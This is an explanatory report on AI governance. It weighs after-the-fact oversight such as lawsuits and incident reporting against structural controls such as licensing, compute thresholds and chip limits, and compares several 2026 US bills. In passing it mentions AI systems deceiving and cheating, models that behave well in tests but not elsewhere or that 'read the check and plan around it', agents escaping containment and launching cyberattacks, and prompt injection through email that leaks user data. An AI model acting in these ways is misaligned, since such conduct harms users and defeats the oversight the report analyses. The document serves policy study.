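# After-the-fact oversight or structural controls for increasingly capable AI

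## What after-the-fact oversight and structural controls are

AI governance covers the laws, agency practices and company commitments that determine who may build and use artificial intelligence, and who is responsible for the damage it does. Much of the debate is about whether governments should let companies release AI models and hold them responsible for the consequences, or decide in advance what they may build and release.

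OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, faced both approaches in 2026. In October at least eight US states sued the company under their consumer protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states said that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches some people to kill themselves or hurt others. They also blamed OpenAI for hacks of other companies by AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. All of the allegations may date from before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections, so the courts may judge a product that OpenAI has since changed. The states doubt that the current version is any safer.

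In June the government had stepped in earlier, before the general public could use a model. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI, on security grounds, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the system that has since developed as de facto licensing, under a framework that the administration had not published by October. A White House official told CNBC in July, however, that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

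The states' lawsuits are *after-the-fact oversight*, which lawyers call "ex post" governance because it responds to conduct or harm once it has occurred. A *structural control* is a rule or physical limit that settles in advance what companies may build, release or run, whether or not anyone has observed harm. An example is a rule that a company may not release a model until a regulator agrees. Structural controls are one kind of "ex ante", or before-the-fact, regulation. California and New York now require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, which is also ex ante regulation but not a structural control, because the developer remains free to release the model.

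### Frontier models and the computing behind them

The dispute is mostly about *frontier models*, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Such a model starts out as a very large set of random numbers with no abilities. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how the developer then trains it by running massive amounts of data through the system until it can write software or solve mathematical problems. The numbers that training produces are the model's *weights*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the think tank CSIS, explains that weights scale the signals that pass between the network's artificial neurons. The weights therefore determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and computers large enough to run them can use the model.

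*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It doesn't measure how fast they run. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later substantial modification.

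*Inference compute* is the computing power used to run a model after training. Each question to a chatbot uses some. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which takes no additional training compute.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. It can then monitor how people use the model, add safeguards, or switch it off. The developer of an *open-weight model* instead publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Smith gives Meta's Llama family as an example. The developer cannot recall the downloaded copies, even if a regulator orders it to.

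### The instruments of after-the-fact oversight

The best-known example is liability, under which a court makes a developer pay for harm. The AI Now Institute's glossary entry *Ex post* compares it with a drug company's liability for harm caused by a medicine already on sale. Liability also gives companies that expect to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, points out that a system of approvals needs regulators who can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, while liability can assign responsibility even where people disagree about how large the risks are. The deterrent is weaker when a company is *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay for the harm it causes.

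Lawsuits can change products as well as compensate people. Fortune reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims over teenagers' addiction to social media, and to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The measures applied only to Meta, though the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

Incident reporting supplies the facts that the other instruments rely on. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". In the US, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Defining which incidents must be reported is harder than setting a deadline.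 The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reach of the EU duty depends on how "serious incident" is defined. Similarly, Congress passed a cyberattack reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later nobody had settled which incidents count, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

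Monitoring after release means watching a model in use, for instance by checking its inputs and outputs for signs of danger. When a problem is found, regulators can investigate and impose fines. Fines may have little effect on very large companies. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes them as often just "a budget line" that rich technology firms plan for each year.

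### The instruments of structural control

*Licensing* legally requires a developer to get official permission before training, using or releasing a model. Smith distinguishes three stages at which a government could require a licence, using the example of Microsoft, whose data centres OpenAI used to train its models. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Licensing only the last stage would miss some dangers, since a spy could steal a model from a badly secured data centre before OpenAI applied to release it.

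The usual comparison is with medicines. According to the AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?*, much of the power of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes from controlling access to the market, since a company has to satisfy the agency before it can sell a drug. A compulsory *pre-release evaluation*, in which someone tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, can look similar but be much weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework built around such a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Under that framework, CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if CAISI missed the deadline.

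A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use it as a stand-in for capability and risk, which are harder to measure. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", a classification that brings duties such as reporting serious incidents. A threshold forbids nothing by itself, and a legislature can attach after-the-fact duties to it as easily as a licensing requirement.

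Chip controls restrict access to the hardware used to train AI. Frontier training needs thousands of advanced chips, which are in short supply. The same 2025 paper proposes that a government could make access to the newest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. Developers who stayed outside the scheme would then find it hard to train a frontier model.

Growth caps limit how quickly a developer may scale up its AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft, would let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. California senator Schiff (2026), arguing for legislation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls for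 "truly independent monitors" inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act relies on *independent verification organisations*, which King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes as private bodies that the government would license to check whether a developer's safety framework is adequate.

Almost all proposals combine both kinds of control. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential proposal, paired licensing and risk assessment before release with monitoring afterward. The SAFE AI Act would add incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). People disagree over which kind to rely on more, and over whether the heavier structural controls are worth having.

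### When a control acts, and what it depends on

These controls can be sorted by whether they act before or after release, but for much of the dispute it is more useful to ask whether they depend on observing the model or restrict something regardless of what the model does. A licence that depends on safety tests and a limit on chips both act before release. The licence works only if the tests reveal how the model will behave, while an official can enforce the chip limit without knowing anything about the model.

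| | Depends on observing the model's behaviour | Restricts inputs or access, whatever the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | A licence to release a model once it has passed safety tests | A limit on the advanced chips a developer may buy |
| **After release** | A lawsuit over harm that a model has caused | An order barring foreigners from a model already in use |

A real example of the bottom right-hand cell is the export control directive that the US government issued on 12 June 2026, which blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. CSIS traces the administration's growing concern to Mythos's skill at finding flaws in software, so observation of the model was part of the background to the order. Applying the order, however, depended only on a user's citizenship and required no judgement about the model.

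Some proposals fall into more than one category. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill of July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Developers would have to build that ability in advance. The Department of Homeland Security could later order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. The growth caps in the SAFE AI Act also fall into more than one category. CAISI would have to measure what each new model can do to enforce a cap on capabilities, but it could enforce a cap on inputs by counting chips or operations.

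The distinction matters because the two columns fail for different reasons. If models came to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, that would undermine a licence based on tests as well as an investigation after an accident, even though the licence acts earlier. A chip limit would be unaffected, but it is crude. It restricts harmless large models as much as dangerous ones, and it does nothing about small models that turn out to be dangerous.

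### The question, in two steps

Three trends have made the choice pressing. Developers train models with more and more compute (training scale), the models can do more (capability), and more people and businesses use them, often as agents that act without a person approving each step (deployment reach). The question is whether these trends weaken after-the-fact oversight and, if so, whether that means structural controls are better.

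After-the-fact oversight works only if someone notices a harm and traces it to a model and its developer, and a court or regulator then makes the developer pay or change course while that still does some good. Growth in AI capability weakens this oversight if it prevents any of these steps, for example by making harm too fast to interrupt or too large for any company to pay for. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, concludes more broadly that all the existing oversight mechanisms it surveys suit technologies that move more slowly, stay within one country's borders, and pose risks that people can describe in advance and mostly undo.

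That conclusion doesn't by itself favour structural controls, because growth in capability can weaken those too. The paper warns that a system under test "can read the check and plan around it", which is a problem for any licence that rests on tests. It still argues that lasting oversight will need licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that compute thresholds count training and leave out inference, so they can miss *non-model gains*, meaning capability that a developer adds after training through more inference compute, better tools or special data. It keeps thresholds as a "useful pre-screen" but does not consider them a way of governing models after training. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a compulsory test is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's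 measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem given the pace of AI.

Structural controls also have drawbacks. Smith, who favours licensing, warns that overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few companies or halt progress unnecessarily. Even if after-the-fact oversight becomes much less effective as AI grows more capable, structural controls could still be worse.

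One argument for structural controls does not depend on AI becoming more capable. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2024) argues that reactive regulation has already failed, because foreseeable problems with commercial AI have harmed vulnerable people who had little or no recourse. It calls for licensing, under which developers would have to meet quality requirements before deploying high-risk systems. The argument from growing capability has to show further that oversight which works tolerably well for today's models will stop working for later ones, and that controls set in advance will hold up better as models improve.

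## The case that oversight after the fact fails as AI grows more capable

People who argue that growing capability will defeat after-the-fact oversight usually stress one or two reasons each. Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. Some harms from capable AI would be too large or too permanent to compensate. Malgieri and Pasquale, who are legal scholars, hold this about serious violations of people's rights. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, fears catastrophes on the scale of whole societies.
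2. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and people may discover them only after release. *Frontier AI Regulation* opens its case for regulation with this premise.
3. Once someone has published or stolen a model's weights, nobody can recall them. *Frontier AI Regulation* relies on this as well.
4. Harm can spread faster than courts and agencies act. Malgieri and Pasquale argue this about lawsuits, which can take years.
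5. As AI systems act on their own and reach more users, it gets harder to trace a harm to its cause and to decide who is responsible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe this difficulty. Their report surveys the science with guidance from more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations.

If all five claims are true, lawsuits and investigations would often start too late, and they could not repair the damage even if they identified the right defendant.

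### Three problems described in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* was the first full statement of this case, and parts of it are now dated. Its 24 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. When they wrote it, an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars to create, and the models in use did not yet seem to them able to severely threaten public safety. They worried that later models might help a non-expert make a biological weapon or might evade human control. They thought three problems would make such models hard to regulate.

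They called the first the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills, including modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, had improved suddenly in several language models. Other researchers disputed whether these jumps were real. The problem exists either way, because people also add abilities to a finished model. Models became better at solving problems when they were asked to reason step by step, or given a calculator or a search engine. Users also find faults late. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, someone discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

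Later research supports this premise. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results on tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. In one study they cite, language models adjusted to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

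The deployment safety problem is that developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model, even when they know what it can do. Users find wordings that get around a model's safeguards, and attackers can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends them the user's private data. According to Bengio and colleagues, such attacks had become harder by early 2026, but users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Taken alone, this is a weak reason to give up on after-the-fact oversight, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a newly discovered weakness for every user at once.

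That remedy is no longer available once other people have the weights, which is the proliferation problem. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. The next month, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT. They later took it offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code for replicating it stayed online. *Frontier AI Regulation* grants that such copying can be harmless or even beneficial, but warns that a dangerous model could spread in the same way, possibly before anyone realised it was dangerous.

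The gap between public and private models has since narrowed. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Websites that host models can take copies down, which stops many casual users but not determined ones. Theft is a more speculative danger, because nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. The worry rests on the weights' value and on research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

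### Who should have to prove what

Malgieri and Pasquale reach a similar conclusion from law. At present a company can generally sell an AI system until a regulator or court finds something wrong with it. They would reverse this for high-risk systems, a category from the draft of the EU's AI Act that includes systems used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Such a system would be unlawful unless its developer showed, before selling it, that it was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. They model this on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which already makes organisations that process personal data responsible for proving that they comply.

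One argument against relying on after-the-fact oversight is that some wrongs are "too serious to be recompensed ex post". Another is that developers know far more about their systems, and often have far more money, than the authorities supervising them. An underfunded regulator therefore has little chance of working out what went wrong inside an opaque system after it has hurt people.

Malgieri and Pasquale add that late action can itself cause harm. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. They think the bans were right, but many users had come to depend on these products and suffered distress when they lost them. By that point the authority would have hurt somebody whether it banned the products or left them alone. If the companies had needed to justify the products before release, the authority might never have faced that choice.

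It is much less clear what would count as proof. Bengio and colleagues note that companies in older safety-critical industries often have to meet reliability targets stated in numbers. Computer scientists can't yet give robust assurances of that kind that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. A regulator that insisted on them could license almost nothing, and under a looser standard the outcome would depend heavily on the regulator's judgement. Malgieri and Pasquale concede that their standard "may not seem administrable now". They suggest applying it first to the largest companies' most troubling practices, for example systems that affect more than a million people. They also want to keep lawsuits and penalties, since a company could get a licence by promising to meet standards and then abandon them.

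### Speed and responsibility

The fourth premise is that AI advances faster than legislation. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft and put into effect. AI agents make this problem worse because people have less opportunity to step in before an agent's mistake does damage.

Many products in healthcare, finance and education run on the same few models, which adds to the problem. A fault in one model can appear at once in every product that uses it. Correcting the fault can also be disruptive, because by then many organisations rely on the model for their daily work.

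Responsibility gets harder to assign as AI grows more capable. If an AI agent at a bank wrongly empties a customer's account, the fault might lie with the company that trained the model, the firm that built the banking software around it, the bank that chose to use it, or the customer who gave it a careless instruction, and each can blame the others. The customer probably can't get the records that would settle the matter, since developers don't publish everything about how they manage risks. Even a customer who clearly wins in court gets little if the defendant can't pay the damages.

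The evidence for this premise is weaker than for the second and third. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with such cases, but they don't claim that it has already failed. They also note that some experts expect liability to play a key part in protecting victims.

### The evidence dilemma

A government that finds all this plausible still has to decide when to act. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

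Several AI companies faced a version of this choice in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, a much weaker result than finding that they would. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, accepting that these might prove unnecessary or inadequate.

If the first premise is true, the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, though often slowly and after it has done some damage, while nobody can reverse a catastrophe. A developer that holds back a model's weights this year can publish them next year, but it can't take them back once they are out. Economists have built formal models of this asymmetry, and the asymmetry is a large part of the appeal of acting early. It doesn't settle the matter, because delaying a release also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited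 from a medical use of the model.

Bengio thinks the evidence now exists. In a February interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The article listed early signs of models deceiving and cheating among the new evidence. In September, he went further in a speech at the UN Security Council, telling governments that AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks against their instructions. He said that the companies building the most powerful systems admit to catastrophic risks, "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". In an October article addressed to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) wrote that the field had predicted most of the recent harms for years or even decades. He admitted that he used to tell himself others would find fixes before it was too late.

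These events can support either side. Bengio takes them to show that the warnings were right and that governments have already waited too long. Someone who favours waiting could reply that the evidence came before any catastrophe, so governments can now write rules for problems they have seen. The disagreement is therefore about whether later warnings will also come in time and whether governments will act on them.

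Governments could avoid part of the dilemma by deciding in advance what evidence will trigger which restriction. Several AI developers have made such promises, known as if-then commitments, in their published safety frameworks. For example, a developer might commit to stronger safeguards once a model can do a particular dangerous task. This saves time arguing about how to respond, but it works only if somebody notices that the model has gained that ability, and the second premise gives reasons to doubt that they will.

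### How much depends on growing capability

Part of this argument is older than today's frontier models. Malgieri and Pasquale proposed their presumption of unlawfulness in *From Transparency to Justification* in May 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Each of the five premises is true of some ordinary product or activity, so the argument from growing capability works only if that growth makes the familiar problem considerably worse.

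| Premise | A familiar case | What growth in AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm beyond compensation | A defective medicine kills a patient | A more capable model could injure far more people at once |
| 2. Late discovery of dangers | A drug's side effect appears only after years of sales | A general-purpose model has too many possible uses to test them all |
| 3. No recall | Someone leaks a confidential document | Copying gets no easier, but the copied model can do more |
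| 4. Harm faster than the law | A lawsuit over a faulty product takes years | Agents act without waiting for approval, and many products share one model |
| 5. Unclear responsibility | Several factories pollute the same river | Agents make more decisions that no person chose |

The fourth and fifth premises depend mostly on how people use AI. A modest model running unsupervised in thousands of companies could make both problems more severe than a highly capable one that a few researchers use under supervision. Size and training compute matter more to the first premise, because they affect how much a model can do and therefore how much damage it could cause.

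The argument also depends most on the first premise. The other four give reasons to expect that oversight will miss some harms or respond late, which is often tolerable when the harm is small enough for someone to pay for it afterwards. So a person who thinks AI accidents will stay about as serious as industrial accidents can accept premises 2 to 5 and still prefer faster incident reporting and better courts to licences. Those two measures can't satisfy someone who expects disasters on the scale of what *Frontier AI Regulation* calls "the disruption of key societal functions".

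### What could fill the gap

If all five premises are true, and the problems they describe get worse as AI grows more capable, then after-the-fact oversight leaves a gap. It doesn't follow that any given structural control would fill it.

The second premise is the clearest example, because people draw opposite conclusions from it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that testing before release is necessary but not sufficient, since dangerous capabilities may emerge only afterwards. It concludes that regulation should start before development begins. A May 2026 commentary in Fortune instead criticises rules such as the EU's AI Act for assuming that people can determine risk in advance, and calls for more attention to how systems behave in use. This is a fair objection to licences that depend on tests, because if a developer can't foresee what its own model will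 do, a licensing official probably can't either. A cap on computing power is cruder but doesn't require that foresight.

The fact that released weights can't be recalled supports structural controls more directly, because only a decision made beforehand can keep dangerous weights from being published. But a release licence doesn't prevent theft, and one country's licence wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues note that Chinese companies have become particularly important suppliers of open-weight models.

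Slow institutions are a problem for both approaches. A legislature that takes years to update its liability law may take as long to pass a licensing law. The licensing agency would then face the capacity problem that the Institute for Security and Technology raised about compulsory testing. An emergency power to suspend a model might address the fourth premise better than a licence would.

Changes to liability law could address the fifth premise without a permission system. Malgieri and Pasquale mention that the European Parliament was then discussing a rule for damages claims over AI systems. Courts would presume that the party using the system was at fault unless that party proved otherwise. Like their licensing proposal, this rule would move the burden of proof away from the victim, but it would apply only after someone had been harmed.

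Bengio's recommendations show that the same diagnosis can support many remedies. DigiconAsia's *Canadian AI pioneer's 2023 warning on AI regulation brought to bear* (2026) reports that he supports a US agency modelled on the FDA, with formal review before deployment. He told The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, that regulators lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, and that governments should require developers to have independent auditors or insurers assess them. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called for guardrails similar to those on nuclear arms, including treaties. Nichols's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports that in October Bengio and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator and for the publication of AI security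 breaches. Publishing breaches is a form of after-the-fact oversight. Insurers have a strong reason to examine a developer's safety only if the developer would have to pay for the harm it caused.

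## Licensing and approval before release

Licensing is the most familiar structural control, because governments already require it for medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors. It is also one of the older proposals for frontier AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for such a law. An independent body would have licensed developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would have had to test their models before deployment and report incidents afterwards.

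Congress never enacted it. The two senators tried again in 2025 with a bill that would have required government testing before advanced models reached the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In 2026 the administration began approving some releases informally, without a licensing law. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) argues that a predictable process needs a statute, so that companies and their customers know the rules.

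Five proposals from the second half of 2026 would set rules for licensing or approving AI models before release. They differ most in how they treat models whose safety is uncertain.

### How a licence would work

A company that plans to train a large model and sell access to it must first work out whether the law applies. Most drafters use a compute threshold, sometimes combined with company size. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* sets out three tiers. Any company above the Act's compute threshold has some duties. "Large" developers, which have revenues above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, have more. "Very large" developers have revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, and only they must hire an outside verifier. The official in charge could raise these thresholds, but the summary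 mentions no power to lower them. If training a dangerous model became much cheaper, a small company could build one without any outside check.

Next, the company applies for approval. A drug company gives the FDA its trial results and details of how it makes the drug. An AI developer would submit the results of its own safety tests, a description of its safeguards, and its plans for protecting the weights and responding to incidents. Even without licensing, the FRONTIER Act would make large developers write and publish most of this, in a safety framework and in a report on each new model. A licensing law would turn these disclosures into an application, and the company would have to wait for a decision before releasing the model.

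Someone other than the developer then has to test the model, or the regulator would have to trust the applicant's own results. The tester could be a government agency or a private body licensed by the government. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Private testers also have a conflict of interest, because the developer pays them. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by requiring licences for testers and a yearly report to Congress on whether they are still independent of the AI industry.

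The tester needs a standard. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the verifier asks whether the developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident that comes about in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that harmed a thousand people one at a time would not meet this definition. Because the test weighs benefits against risks, a very useful model could pass with a risk that would make a less useful one fail. A regulator could instead set a fixed limit, for example that no model may give a novice working instructions for a nerve agent, whatever else it can do. Fixed limits are easier to apply consistently, but they cover only the dangers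 the regulator thought to include.

When the evidence on safety is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under a 1938 US statute, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for the agency's approval. The difference would matter a great deal for AI because tests often end without a clear answer, as the biological-weapons tests of 2025 did. A 1962-style rule would have kept the models in those tests off the market until the developers had better evidence, whereas a 1938-style rule would have let the developers release them unless the government made a case for stopping them.

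If the regulator refuses approval, the developer should at least learn why, have a chance to fix the problem and reapply, and be able to appeal. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require approval, but the rules for its emergency orders show what such protections might look like. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model provisionally for 45 days, or for 90 days after a written finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These limits make it harder for an administration to use the power against a company it dislikes. They also mean that the Secretary would have to make a new finding every 90 days to keep a model suspended, even if it remained just as dangerous.

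After getting a licence, a developer would still have to report incidents, and to apply again after changing the model substantially. Regulators also need penalties large enough to matter. Under the FRONTIER Act, most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. A company that only just qualifies as very large has spent an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the fine would equal about a tenth of that spending. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion over a year, which is more than the company's average annual spending on AI development.

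### The proposals in the United States

Three of the five proposals, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, come from members of Congress who want a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Trahan released a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, so some of the July details may change. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the fourth proposal, the Ban Superintelligence Act, in September (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The fifth is a draft that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers when Politico published it in October.

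| Proposal | What it covers | Who checks | Standard | Who has to make the case | How a model is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator's evaluation rules | The developer, which needs approval | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use and release of frontier models | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards set by government | The developer must meet the standards; the Commerce Secretary decides whether to block | The Secretary blocks the release or issues an emergency order |
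| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Independent verification organisations, for the largest developers | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; no binding federal safety standards | The Commerce Secretary | A temporary emergency order |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and other advanced AI | A new Cabinet-level department | No superintelligence at all | The developer, which needs a permit | No work without a permit |
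| Anthropic's draft | Developers' models and safety practices | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | None set by government | The Commerce Department | A federal court order |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system for releases, but Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three congressional bills, mostly because it covers more than release. Its limits on how fast capabilities can grow, together with its requirement of "meaningful human oversight," would in effect let CAISI forbid fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models do something unintended that harms a third party. Representative Celeste Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, said in a release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a model is widely used. The emergency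 power to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost at once, but most other provisions would start only after the 18-month delay, and until then the SAFE AI Act would work much like the FRONTIER Act.

The Ban Superintelligence Act goes furthest. According to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Developers would also need permits to work on advanced AI. These would deal with dangers that arise before release, which a release licence can't do. But "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and officials would have to recognise that a project was heading towards it before anyone had built it. The permits would probably matter more than the ban in practice, because officials would have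 to decide every month which projects could go ahead.

Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden on the government. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Hashim (2026) reports this criticism in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* and adds that the department could never set standards for the evaluators or say what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome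 audits.

The court requirement has a reasonable motive. The government had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's models in June, and Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. A judge is a real protection against an official who blocks a model for political reasons. But even when officials have honest reasons to block a model, they would have to quickly persuade a judge about a technology that specialists struggle to assess. Anthropic has said it will revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research.

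In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders. They asked, at a minimum, for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI Act would meet all three requests, at least in outline. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both lack binding federal safety standards.

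### How far the comparison with drugs holds

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written extensively about the history of the FDA, examine the comparison between AI regulation and the FDA. They use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which the government requires a minimum amount of experiment on a product, then grants or refuses a licence based at least partly on the results.

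The comparison works best where it concerns information. A patient can't tell whether a pill is safe by looking at it, and the manufacturer has little reason to pay for a trial that might count against its own product. Approval regulation makes the manufacturer produce the evidence. Carpenter argued in earlier work that this can also help the industry, because people are more willing to buy a product when they believe someone competent has checked it. A hospital choosing an AI system is in much the same position as the patient. In its letter, the Office of Sen. Gillibrand similarly defends clear standards as a way to preserve incentives to build and use "trusted American models".

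Carpenter and Ezell, however, think that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule sold at a particular dose for a particular illness, but a frontier model has no comparable definition. Its developer may update it every few weeks, and improvements outside the model itself can add to its abilities after approval. The system people use in June may therefore be able to do things that the system approved in January could not. The developer, the company that builds an application and the firm that runs the computers may also be three different businesses, and it isn't obvious which should hold the licence.

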